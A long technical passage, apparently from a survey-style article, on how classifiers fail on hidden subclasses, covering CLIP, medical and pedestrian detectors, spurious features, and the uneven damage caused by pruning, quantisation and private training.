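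Outside medicine, pedestrian detection has a similar problem. Datasets often label every person just as a pedestrian, so a detector's overall miss rate combines children with adults and people in full view with people half hidden behind cars. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, added 20,115 age labels to existing images to separate children from adults. They report that the proportion of undetected children was 20.14% higher than that of adults, but do not specify in their summary whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite other researchers who found that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

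Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities to see how misses varied with posture and with which parts of the body were hidden. The detectors tended to miss people more often when their elbows were straight, their legs were together, or they were seen from the side. The side view matters because drivers usually see people crossing the road from that angle.

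Detectors' miss rates rose more when a pedestrian's legs were hidden than when the head or upper body was. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet missed 44% of all pedestrians, and its miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector overall, missed 8% at the same threshold, and its miss rate was about 9 points higher when the left ankle was hidden.

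Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that Cascade R-CNN has both the lowest miss rate and the smallest bias. For hidden ankles, that is true if bias is measured in percentage points. But assuming the ankle is hidden in about 40% of pedestrians, the average across all joints, ALFNet misses people about twice as often when the ankle is hidden, and Cascade R-CNN almost three times as often. Cascade R-CNN misses fewer pedestrians than ALFNet whether or not the ankle is hidden, but a larger share of those it misses have hidden ankles.

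### One text prompt per class

The classifiers described so far learned from examples of each label. Many developers now start from a large pretrained model instead, and some use one without any further training on the task, which is called *zero-shot classification*. CLIP, released in 2021, made this approach popular for images. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs so that an image and text describing it receive similar vectors.

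To use CLIP as a classifier, developers write prompts for each class, such as "a photo of a pear" and "a drawing of a pear". They average the vectors of the prompts, usually 80 of them, into a single vector $t_c$ for class $c$. CLIP converts an image $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, and the classifier picks the class whose vector points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c \; \cos\big(e(x),\,t_c\big)$$

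Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Diversity*, explain why this rule can fail on unusual subclasses. The vector for "fox" lies close to images of typical foxes, which are reddish. An Arctic fox is white and looks more like a typical wolf, so its image may lie closer to the vector for "wolf". If all vectors have length 1, the classifier prefers "fox" to "wolf" exactly when

$$e(x)\cdot(t_{\text{fox}}-t_{\text{wolf}})>0.$$

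This condition describes a single flat boundary between the two classes, so the classifier cannot curve it around the Arctic foxes that fall on the wolf side. Averaging more prompts into $t_{\text{fox}}$ moves the boundary but does not curve it.

CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears, 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. Its accuracy was 84.5% on typical foxes and 52.0% on Arctic foxes. The widest gap was among apes, where zero-shot accuracy was 14% on gibbons and 93.5% on other apes. Gibbons are small for apes and resemble monkeys, which were another class in the same task.

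Accuracy on the worst subclasses is also poor when averaged over whole datasets. On four tasks from BREEDS, the benchmark that groups ImageNet classes by appearance, Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's overall accuracy was 78.2%, while the lowest subclass accuracy within each superclass averaged 48.4%. Taking the lowest of several noisy figures exaggerates the gap, though probably not by 30 points unless the subclasses have very few images.

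On photographs of household objects from around the world, accuracy was 51.5% overall and 34.8% for the income group with the lowest accuracy. The gap was much smaller on a second collection of photographs from different regions, where accuracy was 90.2% overall and 86.6% in the worst region.

CLIP had often learned to recognise the subclasses it failed on. To find molten cakes among images of other things, for example, Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images by their similarity to either "cake" or "molten cake". Using the subclass name worked better for the vast majority of subclasses they tried. For molten cakes, it raised average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the right images first, by over 40 points. Representing a class with a single vector therefore discards information that the pretrained model has.

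To reduce these failures, they used a language model to list many varieties of each class, gave each variety its own vector, and scored the class by the 16 vectors most similar to the image. On the BREEDS tasks, this raised overall accuracy to 79.5% and average worst-subclass accuracy to 51.2%. An earlier method called CHiLS, which adds prompts for the subclasses of each class, reached 79.4% and 52.7%. Both methods helped most on the neglected subclasses, but average worst-subclass accuracy was still more than 25 points below overall accuracy.

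Subclass prompts can also lower accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues found that the accuracy of CHiLS fell to almost zero on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. *MYOPIA* (2026) compared an adapted version of CHiLS with plain CLIP on four datasets. The adapted version scored 0.9 points higher on traffic signs, but 2.7 points lower on everyday scenes, 10.0 lower on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 and 10.8 lower on handwritten digits. The digits were a hard case because this version first sorted them by their number of loops, which is awkward to describe in a caption. These are overall accuracies, so some subclasses may have improved even where the total fell.

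These results all come from CLIP and BLIP-2, a similar model from 2023 on which Moayeri and colleagues found much the same pattern. Newer vision-language models can answer in words, without comparing an image to one vector per class, so the flat boundary does not necessarily limit them. The best of these models in *MYOPIA* did much better than plain CLIP on traffic signs and handwritten digits but slightly worse on CIFAR-10, though these are also overall accuracies.

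### Text classifiers

Text classifiers that start from pretrained models also show gaps, though these are smaller than the worst ones found in image classifiers. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) trained DeBERTa-v3, a 2021 language model, on three classification tasks. HateXplain contains social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, HumAID contains tweets about disasters, and WWW2015 contains business reviews. The researchers had records of which community each post targeted, which disaster each tweet was about and which company each review covered, and used them to measure accuracy for each group.

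They did not report results for ordinary ERM training. The closest substitute is focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. The table shows the focal loss results, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the average gap that chance alone would produce if all groups had the same size and true accuracy.

| Dataset | Groups | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap | Gap expected by chance |
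|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 8 | 65.1% | 54.3% | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| HumAID | 5 | 76.0% | 69.5% | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| WWW2015 | 10 | 85.2% | 78.4% | 6.8 | 4.4 |

HateXplain has the largest gap, but nearly half of it could be noise. Its test set has 1,500 posts in eight groups, or fewer than 190 per group on average. The lowest of eight estimates from groups that small will usually be several points too low. HumAID has the smallest gap but the strongest evidence, because its groups have about 600 tweets each. The gap in WWW2015 is not much larger than chance would produce. If the real groups differ in size, as they probably do, chance could account for more of each gap than the table suggests.

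Of the three tasks, HateXplain is the closest to harmful-content filtering. Its groups are target communities rather than kinds of harm, so they can't be used to tell whether a filter catches slurs more reliably than threats. Each community can have hateful, offensive and normal posts, and a low score for one community could mean missed abuse, false alarms on harmless posts or both.

Rao and colleagues compared eight training methods, including some designed to protect weak groups. The best result on HateXplain came from their own method, which uses a large language model to write extra training examples for neglected parts of the data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 57.7% and overall accuracy from 65.1% to 66.2%, which narrowed the gap between them by just over 2 points.

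## Why does training neglect some subclasses?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four causes for the gaps they measured. A subclass may be rare, often be mislabeled in the training data, have subtle identifying signs, or lack a spurious feature that the rest of the superclass has. Several of these causes can affect the same subclass. Untreated pneumothoraces, for example, are less common than treated ones in the CXR14 test set, are often hard to see, and have no chest drain.

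### Rare cases and wrong labels

Some of the evidence for rarity and wrong labels comes from a direct experiment. The researchers retrained their CIFAR-100 network after changing the training data for a single subclass, either dolphins or mountains, both chosen at random. In one version they removed 75% of the subclass's images, and in another they gave 25% of its images a random wrong superclass label.

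| Training data | Subclass accuracy | Superclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, unchanged | 78% | 69% |
| Dolphins, 75% removed | 64% (−14) | 65% (−4) |
| Dolphins, 25% mislabelled | 73% (−5) | 67% (−2) |
| Mountains, unchanged | 90% | 87% |
| Mountains, 75% removed | 71% (−19) | 82% (−5) |
| Mountains, 25% mislabelled | 73% (−17) | 82% (−5) |

Dolphins make up a fifth of their superclass, so their 14-point fall accounts for 2.8 points of the superclass's 4-point fall. The remaining 1.2 points could come from ordinary variation between training runs, and so could the 5-point fall for mislabelled dolphins, which amounts to five test images. The other three falls are probably too large to be explained by that variation. Two subclasses are too few to show how big the effect usually is, but the researchers changed nothing else, so the results are good evidence that scarcity and wrong labels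 can each cause a failure.

Removing images gives the network less variety to train on, with 125 dolphins instead of 500. It also reduces dolphins' weight in the average loss, because they now make up about 6% of their superclass's training images instead of 20%. Counting each remaining dolphin four times would restore the weight but not the variety. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

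Evidence from medical images is harder to interpret. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a network's low sensitivity for cervical hip fractures to support rarity as a cause. However, subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer, and the network found a larger share of them. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 29 subtrochanteric cases, but rarity alone doesn't explain which fractures the network missed.

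Wrong labels can cause a classifier to miss a subclass even when the network recognises it perfectly. With the usual logistic loss, a network minimises its loss by giving each kind of case it can recognise a score equal to the share of those cases labelled positive. A network that perfectly recognised both fractures and worn joints, but was trained on MURA's incomplete labels, would score fractures at 0.92 and worn joints at 0.60, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss every worn joint.

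This would not lower the AUC much, because healthy joints would score lower still. But the AUC for degenerative disease was only 0.76, so the network must also have separated worn joints from healthy ones poorly. The signs of wear may have been subtle, or the radiologists may have left out mainly the mild cases, which would train the network to treat mild wear as normal.

### Subtle features and inherent hardness

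A finding's visibility can matter more than its frequency or the quality of its labels. In MURA, implanted metal was rarer than fractures, and fewer of its labels were correct (85% against 92%). The network still detected all of the metal at 50% specificity, compared with 89% of the fractures.

Some subtle cases are beyond the reach of any training method. Sohoni and colleagues define the *inherent hardness* of a task as the lowest worst-subclass error that any classifier in the available family $\mathcal F$ can achieve:

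$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z=c\big)$$

In the made-up disease scores used earlier to illustrate a shared threshold, the scores of subtle cases were centred two standard deviations above those of healthy patients. A threshold halfway between the two centres misclassifies 16% of each group, and any other threshold misclassifies more of one of them. If the scores already reflect everything relevant in the images, the inherent hardness is 16%, and developers can't lower it by collecting more subtle cases or giving them more weight.

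To reduce inherent hardness, developers need a more flexible family of classifiers or more informative inputs. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that subtle fractures are especially difficult for networks that receive shrunken X-rays. If so, full-size images might help even though a new training method would not.

Sohoni and colleagues contrast hardness with *imbalance*. With imbalance, the model family contains a classifier that does well on every subclass, but ERM picks a different one because the rare subclass barely affects the average loss. If developers knew the subclass labels, they could train directly for the worst-performing subclass and close the gap.

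Many real failures fall between imbalance and inherent difficulty. CIFAR-100's subclasses are all the same size and still showed gaps of more than 30 points, so imbalance cannot be the reason. But those subclasses may not be inherently hard either, since a network might learn to recognise them if each had 5,000 training images instead of 500. Mislabelled subclasses fit neither description, because giving them more weight in training also gives more weight to their wrong labels.

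### Spurious features

ERM uses spurious features because they reduce the average training loss. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time and wrong on every bird with a mismatched background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce the loss on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

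A spurious feature also makes rarity far more damaging. Sohoni and colleagues trained networks with ERM and, for this comparison, chose when to stop training by worst-subclass accuracy on validation data. On U-MNIST, where 8s are scarce but there is no spurious feature, worst-subclass accuracy was 94.5% and overall accuracy 98.0%. On the two datasets with spurious features, the figures were 68.8% and 97.2% for Waterbirds, and 46.3% and 95.1% for CelebA, even though waterbirds on land and blond men make up larger shares of their superclasses than the 8s do. Digits are easier to classify than photographs, though, so the spurious features may not account for the whole difference.

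Comparing groups cannot prove that a classifier relies on the background, because the groups contain different birds. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, avoided this problem by changing the background behind the same birds. He trained a small network on Waterbirds with ERM five times, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy for waterbirds on water was 92.0% on the original images. He then cut out each of these birds and pasted it onto a new background.

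Accuracy was 93.2% when the new background was also water and 40.6% when it was land. The water-to-water images, which were the control, show that cutting and pasting alone did no harm, so the change of background type caused the 52.6-point drop. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell by 26.7 points in the same kind of test.

A classifier can therefore have high measured accuracy on a group and still depend on a spurious feature. An audit would count waterbirds on water as a success, although the network often recognised them by the water and the failure appears only when the water is missing. The Waterbirds dataset is artificial, so we can infer little about other tasks from the size of the drop. But researchers could use the same design to measure how much of the chest-drain gap comes from the drain itself, by editing the drain out of the same X-rays, provided that the editing left no traces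 of its own.

### A worked example of imbalance

Sohoni and colleagues constructed a small example in which one can calculate exactly where training goes wrong. Each case has a list of hidden attributes $Z=(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)$, each equal to $-1$ or $+1$, and every combination of values is a subclass. Numerical features $V$ follow bell curves that depend on the attributes. A fixed function $g$ turns the features into the observed input, $X=g(V)$, and another, $h$, turns the attributes into the label, $Y=h(Z)$. Any attribute that $h$ does not use creates hidden subclasses. In Waterbirds, for example, the label depends on the bird but not on the background.

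The example has two attributes, and the label is simply $Y=Z_2$. The attributes usually agree, and they disagree in a small share $\alpha$ of cases. The classifier observes two features directly:

$$V_1\sim\mathcal N(4Z_1,\;\alpha^2),\qquad V_2\sim\mathcal N(Z_1+3Z_2,\;\alpha^2)$$

$V_1$ is a spurious feature, because it depends only on the attribute that does not affect the label. $V_2$ is enough to classify every subclass correctly, since it is centred at 4 or 2 when the label is $+1$ and at $-4$ or $-2$ when it is $-1$.

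The classifier computes a linear score $w\cdot V$ and predicts $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise, so its decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. The length of $w$ may not exceed a limit $R$. The last two columns of the table give each subclass centre's distance from the boundary as $\alpha$ goes to zero, with a minus sign for a centre on the wrong side.

| Label | Share of all cases | Centre $(V_1,V_2)$ | ERM boundary | Group DRO boundary |
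|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $(1-\alpha)/2$ | $(4,4)$ | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| $-1$ | $(1-\alpha)/2$ | $(-4,-4)$ | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| $+1$ | $\alpha/2$ | $(-4,2)$ | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| $-1$ | $\alpha/2$ | $(4,-2)$ | −1.4 | 2.9 |

When $\alpha$ is tiny, the classifier that ERM learns depends almost entirely on the two common subclasses, at the upper right and lower left. The line that stays farthest from both centres is $V_2=-V_1$. The rare positive subclass at $(-4,2)$ lies below that line and the rare negative one at $(4,-2)$ lies above it, so the classifier gets both wrong. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the clusters also tighten around their centres, so hardly any rare cases fall on the correct side. Worst-subclass accuracy is $O(\alpha)$, which means it falls towards zero at least as fast as a constant times $\alpha$.

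Group DRO minimises the largest subclass loss, regardless of how common each subclass is. Its boundary is the line $V_2=V_1/4$, with both positive subclasses above it and both negative ones below. All four subclass centres are $12/\sqrt{17}\approx2.9$ from the boundary. Worst-subclass accuracy is $1-O(\alpha)$, which approaches 100% as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

The group DRO boundary also has slightly higher overall accuracy, because it classifies almost every case correctly while the ERM boundary misclassifies the rare ones. ERM produces a different boundary because it minimizes average logistic loss, which keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. If we set $R=1$ and $\alpha=0.1\%$ and ignore the small spread within clusters, the loss on the ERM boundary is about 0.003 for a common case and 1.63 for a rare one, for an average of 0.005. On the group DRO boundary, the loss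 is about 0.053 for every case, so the average is about ten times as high.

How rare the subclass must be for this to happen depends on $R$. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero shows that, with $R=1$, ERM misclassifies most rare cases only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.4%. With $R=0.5$, the threshold rises to about 5%. The result also depends on the limit on $w$, which Sohoni and colleagues describe only as a simplification. Without a limit, lengthening $w$ could make predictions on the common cases arbitrarily confident, and the remaining loss would come from the rare cases. ERM would then turn the boundary until it classified them correctly too.

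### Large networks that memorise the exceptions

Modern networks are often flexible enough to classify every training example correctly, including the rare ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that they can still fail on new cases from the same rare groups (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). *Overparameterisation* means making a model larger than it needs to be to reach zero training error.

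The researchers trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, weighting the training examples so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Large networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing. On Waterbirds, worst-group test error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model with no training errors. Average test error nevertheless fell as model size increased on both datasets.

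They argue that a small model can fit the heavily weighted rare groups only by learning what a waterbird or blond hair looks like. A large model can instead use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the exceptions. The memorised details don't help it classify new images.

A simulation in the same work shows why training might favour this solution. In its 3,000 training examples, a spurious feature that is almost free of noise matches the label 90% of the time, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The features that determine the label are so noisy that even the best classifier using them alone gets about 16% of cases wrong, which leaves roughly 480 examples to memorise. If training favours solutions that memorise less, the classifier will learn to rely on the spurious feature.

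In this simulation, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest ones. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made all the groups the same size. Increasing model size therefore hurts the worst group only when there is both a large majority and a spurious feature that is informative compared with the genuine ones.

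The harm from overparameterisation also depends on upweighting rare groups in training. With plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. Overparameterisation can therefore explain why upweighting stops working, but not why ERM neglects rare groups.

Later work fits this narrower reading. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ERM, larger models generally matched or outperformed smaller ones on the worst group. Pretrained models were more likely to improve with size than models trained from scratch, and they did significantly better overall.

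Pretraining on a large, varied dataset can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), a large network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, an extended ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Many other models in the comparison scored near 20%, and their worst-group accuracy had little relation to their average accuracy. A plausible reason is that a pretrained network already has good features for birds, so it relies less on the background.

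Model size alone seems to help least on the subclasses that most need improvement. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models of different sizes on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious features, the background and an object near the car. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on images where both features matched the label, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The models also differed in other ways, so these correlations don't prove that size was the cause, but they suggest that larger models improve partly by making better use of context.

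### Does a coarse label erase its subclasses?

A network could fail on a subclass because it never learned to distinguish that subclass from the rest of the superclass, or because it learned the difference but doesn't use it correctly. In the second case, its features may already contain the information needed to fix the failure, and developers could look for hidden subclasses by clustering those features.

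The coarse label does not itself train a network to separate subclasses. Suppose a network estimates a probability for each breed and adds these up to get the probability of "dog". *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) shows that the loss on the coarse label then has the same derivative with respect to every breed's probability, so when the label is "dog", training pushes the probabilities of Poodle and Dalmatian up equally. Any separation between the breeds has to come from the images and how the network processes them.

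Sohoni and colleagues nevertheless argue that a failing subclass must be separable to some extent in feature space. The classifier's answer depends only on the features, so it would be equally accurate on two subclasses whose features had identical distributions.

Suppose two equally large subclasses have accuracies of 90% and 60%. The first subclass then makes up $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=60\%$ of the cases the classifier gets right, and the second makes up $0.4/(0.1+0.4)=80\%$ of the cases it gets wrong. Assigning correctly classified cases to the first subclass and misclassified ones to the second would therefore put 65% of all cases in their true subclass, compared with 50% for guessing.

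This is a weak guarantee for a rare subclass. If the failing subclass makes up only 5% of the superclass and the accuracies stay the same, it accounts for 17% of the errors. A network that has memorised its training data also makes no errors on that data to sort, so the comparison needs cases the network has not seen.

Other work suggested that long training could erase the differences between subclasses. After a network classifies every training example correctly, further training tends to shrink the features of all examples with the same label towards a single point, an effect called *neural collapse*. If the collapse were complete, subclasses with the same label would have identical features.

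Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the five coarse labels. Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class. Later they collapsed into five, as the theory predicts.

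But the collapse was incomplete, and the small remaining differences still followed the original classes, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five clusters in two, then trained a new final layer with the ten parts as labels. With this layer, the network reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes, about the same as one trained on all ten labels from the start. Beyond the coarse labels, the researchers used only the fact that each one contained two classes.

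Subclasses of a realistic label, however, often look much more alike than airplanes and dogs do. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 standard superclasses of CIFAR-100, the features separated some subclasses and mixed others. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs overlapped with lobsters. The subclasses separated much better when the researchers grouped the same 100 classes at random, which suggests that similarity between subclasses had made them harder to separate.

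How well a network separates subclasses also depends on its type. Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks. On U-MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network, which detects local patterns across an image, separated the digits far better than a network without that design. The classes of CIFAR-10 are all the same size, so the 93% result does not show that a network would preserve a rare subclass as well.

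Theoretical results support both sides. Yang and colleagues proved that a small network trained on four well-separated clusters with only two labels keeps all four apart, but their proof assumes the clusters are equally large. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses a different artificial setting, in which every image has some features common to its superclass and some specific to its subclass. The common features appear in more training images, so a network trained on coarse labels learns them well but barely detects the specific ones, and it fails on difficult cases that require them. With subclass labels, the network learns both kinds at similar speeds.

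Coarse labels can also change how a network organises its features overall. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared a network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes with a similar one trained on just four broad categories. The four categories overlapped in the main dimensions of the thousand-class network's features but occupied separate regions in the four-category network's, so the second arrangement was more than a blurred version of the first. Wide separation between categories is not enough to show how much detail survives within each one.

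If coarse labels lose useful detail, training on subclass labels might seem the obvious answer, and it is the explanation that Seah and colleagues offered for the success of Annalise CXR. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows why it does not always work. The loss on fine labels splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fine}}=\mathcal L_{\text{coarse}}+\mathcal L_{\text{intra-class}}$$

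The second part penalises confusion between subclasses of the same superclass, such as calling a Poodle a Dalmatian. If the boundaries between subclasses largely coincide with those between superclasses, the extra task adds little difficulty and can improve accuracy on the superclass labels. If the two sets of boundaries differ substantially, training may produce a classifier that separates the breeds better but confuses more dogs with other animals.

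## Can a subclass be damaged while overall accuracy stays the same?

A small subclass has little weight in overall accuracy, so a change to a model or its data can ruin accuracy on that subclass and barely move the overall score. Developers often accept a slight loss of overall accuracy to make a model smaller or to protect privacy. An attacker who corrupts the training data can count on them to overlook a loss that small.

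### Pruning and quantisation

Developers compress networks so they can run on phones, in vehicles or on cheaper servers. *Pruning* sets to zero the weights that seem to matter least, often the smallest ones. *Quantisation* keeps the weights but stores them less precisely, for example with 8 bits (256 possible values) instead of 32 bits.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the small loss of accuracy from compression falls evenly on all classes. The researchers trained 30 ImageNet networks without compression and 30 for each kind of compression, then tested whether the accuracy of each of the thousand classes had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

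They also looked for individual images affected by pruning. For each image, they compared the most frequent prediction among the 30 original networks with the most frequent prediction among the 30 pruned ones, and counted the image as affected if the two differed. They didn't need to know the image's true label to do this.

| Network | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed answer |
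|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit quantisation | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit (fixed-point) quantisation | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

At the 5% significance level, chance alone would flag about 50 of the thousand classes, so the results for 30% pruning and 16-bit quantisation are close to what chance would produce. Pruning half the weights is a clearer case of hidden damage, because it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points but significantly affected 170 classes. Some of those classes improved relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

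The image counts need a similar correction. Storing weights with 16 bits hardly changes a network, but about 2,000 of the 50,000 test images still got a different answer. Most of these differences probably come from ordinary variation between separately trained networks, so only the counts at 70% and 90% pruning clearly show an effect of compression.

The affected images were already hard for uncompressed networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. When 85 people inspected a sample of images, they found that 44% of the affected ones required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the labels that pruned networks "forget" are questionable.

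In a follow-up study on CelebA, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of the weights of a network that detects blond hair. Overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the network misclassified dark-haired men as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. The researchers concluded that pruning comes at the expense of under-represented groups.

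That conclusion depends on the measure. The men's false positive rate rose by 50%, but only from 0.93% to 1.4%. Among people who were blond, pruning raised the network's miss rate from 62.7% to 67.9% for men and from 19.1% to 26.8% for women. Blond men, the rare subclass, still had by far the highest miss rate, but it rose by about 5 points, compared with almost 8 for blond women.

### Compression of more recent models

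Newer studies confirm that compression harms performance on some kinds of case more than others, but they disagree about whether rare cases are affected most. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, applied four pruning methods to chest X-ray and skin-lesion networks. With every method, rarer diseases generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower levels of pruning than common ones. Noise may explain part of this, since the rarest X-ray finding has only 55 test images and a noisy score crosses any threshold sooner. But rare diseases also tended to lose more at 95% pruning, a comparison that doesn't depend on when a score first crosses a threshold.

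The size of the damage depended on the pruning method. Networks held up best when the researchers kept the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive and trained the network after pruning. When they instead removed the smallest weights, they did not retrain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) also warns against treating the damage as unavoidable. It traces most of the class-specific damage in small network-intrusion detectors to a recipe that prunes layer by layer, and finds that a smaller part remains once that cause is removed.

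Quantisation can also make a model depend more on spurious features. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, quantised ten CLIP-type models and tested them on photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds. If $A_N$ and $A_C$ are the accuracies on usual and unusual backgrounds, their measure of the gap is

$$\frac{A_N-A_C}{A_N}$$

Simple 8-bit quantisation widened this gap by 2.6 percentage points, and simple quantisation with 4-bit weights widened it by 12.5 points. A method that first rotates the network's internal values, so that rounding distorts them less, did not significantly widen the gap with 8-bit or 6-bit weights, but widened it by 4.0 points with 4-bit weights.

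The 12.5-point result is probably not a silent failure. Write $\delta_N$ and $\delta_C$ for the shares of accuracy lost on usual and unusual backgrounds, and $r$ for the original ratio $A_C/A_N$. The gap then widens by

$$\frac{r\,(\delta_C-\delta_N)}{1-\delta_N}$$

Bouguerra and colleagues report 10.3 points for $\delta_C-\delta_N$. Since $r$ is at most 1, a widening of 12.5 points requires $\delta_N$ to be at least about 18%. This bound is approximate because both figures are averages over many models. A loss of that size on ordinary photographs would show up in overall accuracy, but the smaller effect at 8 bits is easier to miss.

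Evidence from language models suggests that rare cases don't always lose the most. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. After mild compression, the models wrongly answered 22% to 35% of the factual questions they had answered correctly before, even where accuracy barely changed. In those cases, newly correct answers must have made up for most of the losses.

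On one of the two question sets, almost every combination of model and method kept a larger share of its original accuracy on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about famous ones. The pattern was less consistent on the other set. Accuracy on obscure subjects started much lower, so it could fall by fewer percentage points.

Opposite changes in two groups can also cancel out. One 3-bit version chose stereotyped answers about 6 points more often in sentences about men and 4 points less often in sentences about women, so its overall rate hardly changed. But *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found only marginal changes in how unevenly models favoured different groups, except at the most aggressive quantization settings.

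### Private training

A trained network can reveal details about individual people in its training data. *Differential privacy* limits this by bounding how much any one example can affect the trained network. The usual way to achieve it in a neural network is to alter the training steps.

In an ordinary step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and computes a *gradient* for each one, a vector that describes how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. It then changes the weights according to the average. Private training shortens, or *clips*, every gradient $g_i$ longer than a limit $S$ and adds random noise before averaging over the $b$ examples:

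$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed why this affects rare cases most. They trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of each other digit. With $S=1$, the 8s could add a total length of at most 2 or 3 to the sum, compared with up to 28 for another digit, while the noise was the same for both.

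Clipping also shrinks gradients more for cases the network has not yet learned, because those gradients are longer. Late in private training, the average gradient had a length of about 110 for the 8s and 11 for the common digits, so clipping to length 1 shrinks them by factors of about 110 and 11.

Without clipping or noise, accuracy was 97% on 8s and 99% on 2s. Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. Together they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%. In a test set with the same mix of digits as the training data, 8s would make up 0.9% of the images, so their 20-point drop in accuracy would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

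The same work reports larger losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. These groups are closer to real subclasses, but the evidence is weaker. The darker-skinned faces came mostly or entirely from a different photo collection than the lighter-skinned ones, and the collections may differ in other ways. To make the tweet task easier, the researchers gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both the correct answer and the dialect, so the result may partly show that private training has trouble learning a rare emoji. Rarity doesn't fully explain the losses, because private training did well on reptiles in a collection of nature photographs even though they were relatively rare.

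Some obvious remedies conflict with privacy. Repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight invalidates the usual privacy guarantee, because each one then has more influence on the model. Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the guarantee, and longer training did not close the gap.

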